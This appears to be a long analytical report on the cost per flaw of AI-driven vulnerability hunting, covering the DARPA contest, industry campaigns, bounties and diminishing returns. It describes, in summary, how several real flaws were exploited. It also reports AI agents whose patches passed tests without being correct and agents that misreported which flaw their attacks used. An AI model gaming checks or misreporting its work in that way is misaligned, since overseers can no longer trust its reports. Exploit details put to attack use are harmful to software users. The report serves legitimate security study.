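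### What fuzzing found without AI

Finding many of the planted flaws didn't require a language model. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the challenges after the contest, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each test program. Over three runs, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws and used 8,906 CPU hours. At an assumed price of five cents per CPU hour, the runs would cost about $450, or $13 per flaw.

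The comparison favors fuzzing. The researchers ran it only on test programs that could reach a planted flaw, whereas the competing systems faced 301 test programs and had to decide where to focus. The fuzzers also stopped once they had found every planted flaw they could reach, which is impossible to arrange in real software. They ran in a laboratory, too, where people could fix any technical problems. Still, the result means that a much older and cheaper technique could have found a good part of what the teams paid for.

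Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where triggering a flaw often requires an input with meaningful structure, such as a valid XML document, and where many of the planted flaws made the program hang or run out of memory. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to language models. Some of these flaws were in code that ran only after the program had decompressed the input or decoded its special characters. A fuzzer's random changes to a compressed file nearly always corrupt it, but a model can read the code, work out what the decompressed data has to contain, and write a short script that compresses it correctly.

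Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, so models were especially good at identifying the flaw in a change that somebody had already singled out. They did less well when reaching a flaw required a long calculation. One planted flaw in curl lay behind AES encryption and another layer of encoding, and neither the fuzzers nor any team's system reached it.

Dividing all the model spending by these 22 flaws gives about $3,600 per flaw, a rough estimate of what the models' contribution to the search cost. The true figure could be lower, since some of that spending went to writing patches and assessing warnings, or higher, since the cost of the computers that ran the models' test inputs is counted separately.

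### How crashes changed the prices

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gap between the teams' scores came from how reliably their systems ran. The most likely cause was a single Wireshark challenge in the third of the contest's seven phases. Wireshark has 47 test programs for fuzzers, each about 21 gigabytes once compiled, or roughly a terabyte in all. A system that didn't manage its disks carefully could fill them and fail. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive until the Wireshark challenge but scored little after the third and fourth phases. Zhang and colleagues can't be sure of the cause, because the teams recorded only part of what their systems were doing.

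Lacrosse's one accurate proof cost $7,800 because the system's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Team Atlanta's system was the most reliable, but even it silently failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for reading Office documents.

Breakdowns can also make a system look cheap. If a system stops after the early challenges, its average leaves out both the flaws in the later ones and the cost of searching for them. Theori's $935 and Trail of Bits' $1,410 may be low partly for this reason. Team Atlanta's system kept working through all seven phases, including the heavy Wireshark challenges at the end, so its $2,400 may be the more realistic cost of a full search.

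Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably did only ordinary fuzzing and simple AI patching would have finished in the top three. This supports the view that the search system matters more than the model, though not quite in the way its advocates usually argue, because much of the missing engineering involved disk space, memory and compilers rather than security.

### Patch accuracy

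The teams' patches varied far more in quality than their proofs did. The last column below shows each team's total spending per accurate patch.

| Team | Patches submitted | Accurate | Share accurate | Spending per accurate patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | $3,330 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | $2,080 |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | $1,590 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | $5,390 |
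| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% | $5,250 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | $13,270 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | $7,800 |

Theori had the lowest cost per accurate patch, and the organisers gave it an award for that, but two out of three of its patches were wrong. Most of the bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the system submitted several for the same flaw without checking for overlap. The accuracy penalty took 16.3 points off Theori's score, which dropped it from second place to third. That reduced its prize by $1.5 million, nearly fifty times the system's spending on computers and models.

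In an ordinary project, maintainers would have to read and reject those 43 bad patches. Theori's $1,590 per accurate patch doesn't include that work. Shellphish paid over three times as much but would have wasted none of the maintainers' time. Its system fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which probably helped, although its 11 patches are too few to prove much.

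Zhang and colleagues also tested how cheaply Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, could repair the planted flaws. They gave it a working proof for each flaw and let it try three times. It fixed 33 of the 63 flaws for $119.53 in model fees, or less than $4 per flaw fixed. It had produced patches that passed every automatic test for 53 flaws, but experts who read the patches found no correct one for 20 of them. In one image library, a patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. In other cases the agent put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop without fixing its cause.

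Finding these mistakes took one person-week of expert work. Almost any salary would make that week cost more than the patches themselves.

### What the bills leave out

The published spending covers only the scored round. Trail of Bits says each finalist had also received $2 million to improve its system in the year before. That comes to $14 million, about 39 times what the teams spent in the final. Including it would raise the cost per planted flaw from about $6,600 to about $266,000. The higher figure overstates the cost of using systems that anyone can now download and run for free, since the development cost is spread over every later search. But a company building its own system from scratch would have to include development in its costs.

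The bills exclude the teams' three practice rounds, which had separate budgets. According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), the first round allowed $20,000 for computing and $10,000 for models to attempt just two challenges. The bills also exclude the cost of the experts who checked the real flaws and reported them to maintainers, as well as the prizes, which DARPA put at more than $29 million over the whole contest.

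### The follow-on programme

After the final, DARPA and its partner agency for health research offered the seven teams another $1.4 million for using their systems on important real-world software. Each team could earn up to $200,000. Cybersecurity Dive reports that when the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. DARPA had paid out $830,000 of the prize money.

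That is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, which matches the increments in which DARPA had said it would pay. The figure is a reward and doesn't measure what the searches cost. Cybersecurity Dive describes $10,000 as the most a team could earn for any one project, and DARPA also considered how the teams worked with maintainers. DARPA had compared its $152 figure favourably with bug bounties, but it paid about as much as a good bounty for results in real software.

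The money also paid for work the contest had not required. The teams had to adapt their systems to flaws nobody had planted for them to find, and write reports for people instead of a scoring program. Some of the $1.4 million went unclaimed, and infrastructure operators were slow to accept help. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators.

The systems are no longer a good guide to current prices. Carney's slides list the models each team used most, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o3, and newer models have overtaken all of them. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, which would lower engineering costs as well as change the cost of a run. The organisers have released the challenges and all seven systems, so researchers could rerun the systems with newer models and measure how much the price per flaw changes.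 They would have to allow for the chance that the newer models were trained on the answers, since the challenges are now public.

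## What companies and research groups report paying

Companies and research groups that search real software choose their own targets, track their own spending and decide which results to publish, whereas in DARPA's contest the organisers chose the targets and recorded every team's bill. The prices these groups have reported since late 2025 range from about $16 to about $3,100 per flaw. Few of these prices cover the same things, and a low price does not always mean the search was good.

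### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Anthropic published the best-known cost figure in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

The old flaw lets anyone who can connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, which are stretches of data it has sent but the other computer has not acknowledged. It doesn't check where an acknowledged stretch begins. An attacker can give a starting point so far outside the valid range that the arithmetic overflows, and OpenBSD treats the point as both before the gap and after everything acknowledged so far. It deletes the only gap on the list, tries to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashes. Neither mistake does harm without the other,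 which may be why reviewers missed the flaw for so long.

The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have picked it out in advance. Before the search, the relevant price is an expected cost:

expected cost of finding a flaw = average cost of a run ÷ chance that a run finds it

The average run cost under $20. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, the expected cost of finding it is $20,000 at $20 a run. This is a rough estimate because it rests on a single success. If every run had the same chance of finding the flaw, one success in a thousand runs would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000. The expected cost could then be from $3,600 to $800,000.

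The $50 figure does apply to finding the flaw again when somebody already knows where to look, as an attacker who has read the patch would. Pesoli and colleagues warn against judging a system by how well it reproduces known flaws, because the hard part of a real search is getting to the right code without a hint.

Pesoli and colleagues also reject calling the old flaw a "$20,000 bug", because the $20,000 paid for the whole search, which produced several dozen other findings. Taking "several dozen" to mean between 24 and 48, they get an upper limit of $417 to $833 per finding. The price per useful finding would be higher if some findings were duplicates or harmless, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how many were. They also don't itemise the $20,000, which probably leaves out the work of building the harness, the contractors who checked serious findings and the time of OpenBSD's developers.

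Mythos Preview launched at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. Anthropic charges 60% less for Mythos 5.1. If the $20,000 reflects the launch price, the same number of tokens would now cost about $8,000 with Mythos 5.1.

### Code that fuzzers had already searched

Anthropic also ran its model on the video library FFmpeg several hundred times, for about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues mention the 16-year-old decoder flaw, further bugs in the code for three video formats and "many others", but give no total, so outsiders cannot calculate a cost per flaw. AddressSanitizer confirmed the crashes, and the team had not yet seen a false positive. The 16-year-old flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the intended memory, but it is not critical, and Carlini and colleagues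 think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

In June 2026, the security startup depthfirst reported finding 21 new flaws in FFmpeg for about $1,000 of computing, or $48 each. *Examine Your Assumptions*, a newsletter post, says that Anthropic's Mythos found the 16-year-old flaw for roughly ten times as much. This repeats the "$20,000 bug" mistake, since Anthropic's $10,000 also paid for finding many other flaws. depthfirst may well have been cheaper, but we can't tell by how much without the total number of flaws Anthropic found. The post also doesn't say which model depthfirst used, how many runs it did or how it confirmed the flaws.

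Revelio, the two-model system from Berkeley, has much better records, though its two published accounts differ. The team's first post reports 14 manually confirmed security issues from scans of nine projects for $300, or $21 per issue. The later *Revelio* paper reports 19 confirmed vulnerabilities from seven projects for the same $300, or $16 each. The cost per project ranges from $18 to $46 in the post and from $29 to $62 in the paper, so the two probably don't describe exactly the same scans.

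The paper is unusual in giving the cost of each project. Revelio found five flaws in libheif, an image library, for $29, or about $6 each. It found one in DNSMasq, a network program common in home routers, for $51. It used the same models and settings for both, so the target alone can change the cost per flaw almost ninefold.

The cost per flaw depends nearly as much on which flaws are counted. Hou and colleagues left out 16 crashes in which the program tried to use an empty memory address, because maintainers seldom treat these as security problems. Including them would lower the cost to $9 per flaw. Counting only the ten flaws that maintainers fixed within about two weeks would raise it to $30, and counting only the seven rated high or critical in severity would raise it to $43. These figures cover only model calls, not the server, the researchers' time or the work of building Revelio.

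An agent can also have a low cost per flaw and still miss many flaws. Hou and colleagues tested Revelio and three general coding agents on 100 projects with one known flaw each. Sorcar had the lowest cost per flaw, at $6.27, but missed the most flaws. It found 31 of the known flaws and no others. Revelio cost $9.10 per flaw and found 175, including 69 of the known ones. Every agent was told which file contained the known flaw, so these costs benefit from some of the same hindsight as the $50 run.

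### WordPress for the price of a takeaway

Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* reports that an AI system found more than 300 critical flaws in WordPress plugins, or add-ons, in 72 hours of scanning, at about $20 each. WordPress runs about a third of all websites, and outside developers have written more than a million plugins for it. Researchers from two security firms, TrendAI and CHT Security, built the system in three days. It reads plugin code, sets up a test site and tries out each suspected flaw in a browser. In one case, it used a flaw in a plugin to roll the plugin back to an older version, then attacked the flaws in that version.

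The figure of $20 per flaw is hard to reconcile with the 222 million tokens in the system's own log. More than 300 flaws at $20 each comes to at least $6,000, or about $27 per million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the more expensive models on general sale at the time, cost at most $25 per million tokens, and that price applied only to output tokens. Agents mostly use input tokens, which are much cheaper. Either the $20 includes more than tokens, or the log covers only part of the work.

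The price of finding a flaw does not include verification. The researchers verified every flaw by hand, which took 30 to 60 minutes each. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assume for experts, this adds $50 to $250 per flaw, several times the price of finding it.

Steven Yu of TrendAI warned that the price depends on the quality of the code and may not hold for other software. Solo volunteers with no money for security maintain many of the WordPress plugins. The WordPress core, which every WordPress site runs, is a much harder target.

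Even so, Adam Kues of the security firm Searchlight Cyber found a flaw in WordPress's core for a similar sum in July 2026. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes how Kues told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to search for at least six hours with up to four agents. WordPress accepts several requests in one bundle and keeps one list of its checks and another of the actions to take. A malformed request adds an entry only to the first list, so the lists no longer line up, and WordPress checks a request under one set of rules but carries it out under another. The model used this to send its own commands to the database, and about four hours later it had a way to take over the whole site. WordPress released a fix on July 17, and attackers were exploiting the flaw on a large scale within two days.

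Kues's price of about $25 represents half of a week's allowance on a $200 subscription plan. Someone paying by the token might have paid far more. The figure excludes any earlier searches that failed, as well as the day Kues then spent working out what the model had done and writing a report. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) calls Kues's judgment the most important part of the process, since Kues chose the target, directed the model and checked its claims.

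### Smart contracts, where a flaw has a cash value

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules. A flaw in one can let a thief take the money directly, so researchers can compare the cost of finding the flaw with the amount it would let a thief steal. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in work for Anthropic, began with 9.4 million contracts added to one blockchain over six months. They kept those that issued a tradable token, had been traded in the past month, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available to trade. That left 2,849 contracts, none with a known flaw.

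In October 2025, an agent based on GPT-5 ran once on each contract, at a total cost of $3,476, or $1.22 per run. A finding counted only if the agent's attack made a profit on a simulated copy of the blockchain, and two did. In one contract, the developers had written a calculator for estimating rewards but forgot to make it read-only, so every estimate added tokens to the caller's account. The two attacks would have earned $3,694, an average of $1,847 each. The average cost per flaw found was $1,738, leaving a profit of $109 per flaw.

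The result depends on only two flaws, and finding one fewer would have doubled the cost per flaw and turned the profit into a loss. The researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same contracts and apparently found the same two flaws, but they calculated the cost per flaw from GPT-5's bill alone because it was lower. Adding Sonnet's bill would push the cost above $3,476 per flaw. The study is still one of the more trustworthy ones here because it reports a fixed list of targets and the cost of every GPT-5 run, including the 2,847 that found nothing.

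### OpenAI's $1.2 million search of Linux

The largest campaign with a published cost took place in mid-October 2026, when OpenAI used an unreleased model to look for ways an ordinary user of a Linux computer could gain full control of it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of agents picked out the 7% of the kernel that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach. Others examined that code and reported 2,308 candidate flaws within 12 hours. Further agents reproduced 1,724 of these, and 1,169 led to a working attack. After merging attacks that relied on the same flaw, OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The campaign cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per vulnerability.

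In an earlier run, the agents reported 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check. Its researchers also review every attack, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the maintainers, and the $1,280 doesn't include the researchers' time.

It is not clear how many of the 948 flaws were new. By the end of the ten-day project, maintainers had patched 61, another 43 had patches on the way, and another 299 were being discussed in public. Help Net Security presents this as a quick response by the maintainers, while TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* infers that some of the flaws were already known. If other people had found all 403 independently, the remaining flaws would have cost about $2,230 each.

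OpenAI had run a similar search in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, that search found 166 flaws of the same kind for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost per flaw fell by almost 60% in three months. The new model probably accounts for some of the drop, but OpenAI may also have improved the harness.

The engineering behind such a search may also be getting cheaper. On its page about Patch the Planet, its programme for sending findings to maintainers, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber helped Trail of Bits set up a testing lab in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that this would ordinarily take at least several weeks by hand.

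Few reports give the cost of bug hunting with Google's models. *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that Wiz Research used Gemini 4 Argon to find two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, days after another firm found them with GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives no cost for either search.

### The prices side by side

The table shows each bill divided by the number of distinct flaws, as far as the operators' counts allow. A dash marks a figure missing from the accounts discussed here.

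| Target and searcher | Model | Runs | Spending | Flaws | Confirmation | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven C and C++ projects, Revelio | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | one scan per project | $300 | 19 | crash oracle, then manual review | $16 |
| WordPress plugins, TrendAI and CHT Security | – | 95 tasks | about $6,000 (implied) | over 300 | test on a live copy, then manual review | about $20 |
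| WordPress core, Searchlight Cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | one search of about ten hours | $25 share of a subscription | 1 | working attack, official fix | not comparable |
| FFmpeg, depthfirst | – | – | about $1,000 | 21 | – | about $48 |
| FFmpeg, Anthropic | Mythos Preview | several hundred | about $10,000 | – | crash oracle | – |
| OpenBSD, Anthropic | Mythos Preview | about 1,000 | under $20,000 | several dozen | – | at most $417 to $833 |
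| Linux kernel, OpenAI, October 2026 | unreleased | – | $1,213,430 | 948 | working attack, then manual review | $1,280 |
| Smart contracts, Xiao and colleagues | GPT-5 | 2,849 | $3,476 | 2 | profitable attack in simulation | $1,738 |
| Linux kernel, OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $513,690 | 166 | working attack | $3,100 |

None of these prices includes the human work of checking, reporting and fixing the flaws.

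### Why the prices differ

Revelio's and OpenAI's costs cover different amounts of work, so the 80-fold difference between them does not measure relative efficiency. Revelio stops once an input crashes the program. OpenAI's $1,280 also covers building an attack that takes over a computer with its normal protections switched on, and writing a patch. Dividing the same bill by the 1,724 candidates that OpenAI's agents reproduced gives about $700 each, which is within the range for OpenBSD, though the 1,724 may include duplicates.

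The flaws also differ in what an attacker could do with them. Hou and colleagues think about half of Revelio's 19 flaws would only allow something like crashing a program. Each of OpenAI's 948 gives an attacker full control of a computer, but only if the attacker already has an account on it. Kues's single flaw let a stranger take over a website.

The severity of the flaws AI finds depends partly on where operators choose to look. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers compared flaws AI had probably found with other flaws. Half of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws low risk, compared with 69% of the others. The researchers attribute these differences largely to operators pointing their agents at infrastructure and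 other sensitive code. So these prices may be a poor guide to the cost of finding flaws in ordinary software.

The cost also depends on how common flaws are in the target. The plugin researchers searched code that few experts had checked. Most of the smart-contract agent's spending probably went to contracts with no profitable flaw. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker could cut the cost by screening those contracts out first.

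Selective publication probably makes prices throughout the table look too low. Suppose ten researchers each use $25 of a subscription to search WordPress, and one finds a flaw and writes about it. The published price is $25, but the ten together spent $250. Nobody knows how many such searches fail. In their review of the field, *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) note that many reports come from the organisations that build the systems and that their claims are rarely comparable. TechRadar thought OpenAI's report on Linux read like marketing for its next model.

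This problem is smaller in the studies by Hou and colleagues, who chose their projects at random, and Xiao and colleagues, who searched every contract that passed their filters. Kues, by contrast, reports a single success, and Anthropic chose the two searches, out of many, for which it reported costs. The cost of Anthropic's earlier search of Firefox is not public, although the number of vulnerabilities it found is.

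### Why a bounty is not a cost

Operators often compare their costs with bug bounties, as DARPA did. OpenAI took the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests, Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, had paid for similar Linux flaws and multiplied them by 948, which gave $18.9 million to $66.3 million, or 16 to 55 times what the search cost. Cybernews' *OpenAI's agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* concludes that having people find the flaws would have cost OpenAI over $66 million.

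A bounty is the price a buyer pays for one successful report. It doesn't show how long the finder worked, and it leaves out the people who searched the same program and earned nothing. Pesoli and colleagues explain that the price depends on how useful and scarce the flaw is, its legal risks, and the buyer's alternatives. The cost of finding flaws affects how many come up for sale, but doesn't set the price of any one of them.

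*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests agents on known flaws in web browsers. During the tests, one agent happened to trigger an unknown flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The researchers developed it into a full attack, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty, which would have been the same whatever the flaw cost to find. The extra cost of finding the flaw was close to zero if the tests would have gone ahead anyway, but it would have been the cost of the entire project if the researchers had been searching for new flaws.

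Multiplying one bounty by hundreds of flaws also doesn't give a realistic total. Google's reward programmes paid out a little over $17 million in 2025, a record, for reports on all its products. OpenAI's lower estimate for one search of one program is more than that. No buyer has offered to pay the single-flaw price for each of 948 Linux flaws, and selling that many would lower the price. A more realistic comparison uses the 21 attacks OpenAI's system produced that met the rules of kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for Linux. They cost $32,936 to produce, or about $1,570 each. ENTER.CO puts their value at about $1.5 million, but only if Google accepts them all.

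Brokers pay more than bounty programmes because they are buying a reliable attack that nobody else knows about. Searchlight Cyber cites a broker price of $500,000 for a flaw like the one Kues found, which Kues reported to WordPress instead of selling to a broker. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker's offer of $5 million to $7 million for attacks on iPhones. Cheap searches don't necessarily produce the attacks brokers want. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox and got two crude attacks, which worked only with some of the browser's protections removed.

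Bounties and costs are more loosely linked over time. Many hunters will stop if bounties don't cover what they typically spend, including on failures. If AI makes searching much cheaper than the bounty, more people will search and reports will multiply. Something like this may be happening at Wordfence, a security company that pays for flaws in WordPress software. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions made with AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by April. Wordfence pays out around half a million dollars a year. If it spent all of that on 300 flaws like those the plugin researchers found in three days, it could pay less than $1,700 for each.

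## How many new bugs each further attempt finds

The price per bug that operators publish is an average over a whole search, but anyone deciding whether to pay for more runs needs to know the cost of the next new bug. That cost usually rises during a search, because later runs keep finding the same bugs as earlier ones, and the remaining bugs are ones the model tends to miss.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

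Suppose one run has probability p of finding a particular bug. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Each bug in a program has its own probability, pᵢ for bug i. Adding up the chances for all the bugs gives the expected number of distinct bugs after n runs:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

The next run adds bug i to the total only if it finds the bug and all n earlier runs missed it. The probability of that is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so:

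cost of the next new bug = price of a run ÷ Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

A hypothetical program has 10 easy bugs and 100 hard ones. Each run has a 10% chance of finding any given easy bug and a 0.1% chance of finding any given hard one. A run costs $20, about what it cost in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD.

| Runs | Spending | Expected distinct bugs | Average cost per bug | Cost of the next new bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
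| 10 | $200 | 7.5 | $27 | $45 |
| 100 | $2,000 | 19.5 | $102 | $221 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 73 | $273 | $544 |

The average cost per bug understates the cost of finding more. The formula predicts that an operator who has found 73 bugs for $20,000 will find only 23 more with the next $20,000.

The cost of the next bug is also roughly what an attacker with the same model would pay to find a new one, if the developers have fixed everything found so far. In the example, the search raises that cost from $18 to $544. Continuing a search can therefore be worthwhile for defenders for a while, even though each new bug costs more than the last.

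### Why returns fall slowly

If all bugs were equally hard to find, a search would soon stop finding new ones. If each run had a 1% chance of finding any given bug, 69 runs would find half of the bugs, the next 69 would find half of the rest, and after 1,000 runs almost none would be left.

Returns fall more slowly when the chances of finding each bug in a run vary widely, because later runs still find harder bugs after the easier ones have been found. Suppose a program has ten bugs at each of four levels of difficulty, and a run has a 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% chance of finding a given bug, depending on its level. The expected totals are 7.6 bugs after 10 runs, 17.4 after 100 and 27.3 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in spending finds about ten more bugs, so the cost of each new bug rises steeply.

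Researchers first measured this pattern in language models on tasks other than bug hunting. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On a benchmark that involves repairing real software faults, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. For several models, coverage grew by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in attempts.

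High coverage is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when Brown and colleagues chose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a scoring model, the share of correct answers rose by only about one percentage point. In bug hunting, extra runs without a crash oracle also produce extra claims that somebody has to check.

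Coverage grows slowly even though the chance of failing at any single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential pattern for each problem and traced the slow overall growth to a small share of problems with tiny success rates. They proved that, for a large number of attempts n, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to n⁻ᵇ when the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. A small b means many very hard problems. Halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts if b is 0.5, and sixteen times as many if b is 0.25.

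Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports this explanation. In the researchers' data on attempts to get models to answer harmful prompts, it answered every prompt within the allowed number of attempts. It had no group of very hard prompts, and the share of prompts still unanswered fell faster than the slow pattern predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also forecast the results of many attempts from a few, by estimating how success rates vary across problems. In tests on artificial data, this needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute than extending the curve directly. Bug hunters can't use the method unchanged, because it uses the number of problems that no attempt has solved. Those can be counted in a benchmark, but nobody knows how many bugs remain to be found in a program.

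### The exponential cost of fuzzing

Fuzzing had shown the same pattern years earlier. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that each additional bug within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it. But doubling the machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. They calculated that 512 machines could expose the known vulnerabilities in under a minute, compared with nearly six hours for one machine.

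They illustrate the result with a hypothetical case in which Google's 25,000 machines stop finding bugs, so it rents 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find five more in a month, and even then might find fewer.

Böhme and Falk simulated these huge fleets by recording ordinary fuzzing runs and compressing the timestamps, as if a faster fuzzer had produced the same inputs sooner. The simulation leaves out the effort of coordinating many machines, so real costs would be higher. The pattern had exceptions. On Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, a library for reading XML files, progress suddenly sped up during a three-month run before settling into a steady pattern again.

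Their explanation uses the same formula for S(n). They compare fuzzing to drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back. New colours come quickly at first, then rarely. Whether costs grow exponentially depends on how the probabilities are spread, as in the example with four levels of difficulty, and doesn't follow from the formula alone.

### Whether agents follow the same law

Separate runs of an agent with the same prompt also resemble draws from an urn, so the formula should apply to them. But a bug that fuzzing is very unlikely to find may be easy for an agent, as the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw was. Once new bugs become expensive to find by fuzzing, an operator can therefore switch to an agent and start on a new curve.

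In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) fuzzed 11 programs for 72 hours each, by which time the fuzzer had covered the code that was easy to reach and its progress had slowed. They then gave the accumulated inputs to five models, each of which worked on every program for 12 hours without a break. The models wrote new inputs to reach untested code and looked for bugs along the way.

The models made 18 confirmed detections of 13 distinct bugs in six programs, or about 51 hours of agent time per distinct bug. The best model found seven bugs and the worst found none. No model found any in the other five programs, which included OpenSSL and PHP. The results show that agents can find bugs in programs that have already been fuzzed for a long time, although Shi and colleagues also counted leaks and wrong results, which a fuzzer might trigger without anyone noticing. They report only the totals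 after 12 hours, so we can't tell whether the agents were still finding new bugs when they stopped.

An agent also differs from a fuzzer in what it can carry over during a long session. It can learn how a program works, build tools for testing it and avoid bugs it has already reported. If it does, its chance of finding each bug changes as it works, so returns don't have to fall steadily.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. It tested seven models on 12 compiled components of the Windows kernel, without source code or any hint about where bugs might be. Each model could write three million tokens per component. A bug counted only if it crashed a fresh copy of Windows. A language model removed duplicates, with some human corrections. The table shows how many new bugs three of the models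 found with each successive million tokens per component, and what the whole search cost.

| Model | First million | Second million | Third million | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | $4,318 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | $4,120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | $208 |

If each doubling of spending found the same number of new bugs, as in fuzzing, the third million would add about 60% as many bugs as the second. Grok and DeepSeek did worse. Grok sent 12 reports in each of the last two periods, but only one of the final 12 was a new bug. If spending was even across periods, that bug cost nearly $1,400.

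Sol did much better than the fuzzing pattern predicts. Its first 51 bugs cost about $29 each and the other 65 about $43 each, a mild increase for three times the budget. If each attempt had the same fixed chance of finding each bug, the expected number of new bugs would fall with every attempt, so the rise from 22 to 43 new bugs came either from chance or from the agent building on its earlier work.

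Chance is possible because Kim and colleagues ran each model only once per component in this comparison. They did run Sol repeatedly with different disassemblers, tools that turn compiled code into something more readable. With the disassembler used in the main comparison, it averaged 46 bugs in the first million tokens and 24 in the second. With another, Binary Ninja, it averaged 41 and then 46. So returns held up over at least twice the budget in one of these setups, and fell by half in another. (OpenAI, which makes Sol, supported the experiments with a grant.)

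These were longer sessions, and studies that instead restart the agent from scratch show a clearer decline. In *Patch-to-PoC*, an agent reproduced 56 of 100 known Linux flaws in one run and 52 in a second, but only 63 in the two combined. If all the flaws had been equally hard, the two runs should have covered about 79. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one, and further attempts added none. For most of the flaws, therefore, the agent was either very likely to succeed or had almost no chance, and more runs would have wasted money.

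Repetition helped more in *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a test by AISLE that had ten inexpensive models scan the files containing 95 known vulnerabilities, four times per case. On average, one pass found 68% of what all four found together. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on a real application whose flaws were not yet public. The second run added new flaws equal to about a tenth to a half of an average run's total, depending on the combination.

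Very few published curves plot distinct, confirmed and previously unknown bugs against runs or dollars spent. The Windows results come closest, but they have only three points per model and include bugs Microsoft has since fixed. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD could supply a much better curve if the company published which runs found which bugs.

### Estimating what the next run will find

An operator can estimate the value of another run without knowing any of the probabilities. The method, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the bugs that have turned up in exactly one run:

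expected new bugs in the next run ≈ number of bugs seen once ÷ number of runs so far

When new bugs are rare, this is also roughly the chance that the next run finds anything new. If most known bugs have turned up repeatedly, the search has probably found nearly everything it can, but if many have turned up only once, there are probably others like them that no run has found yet.

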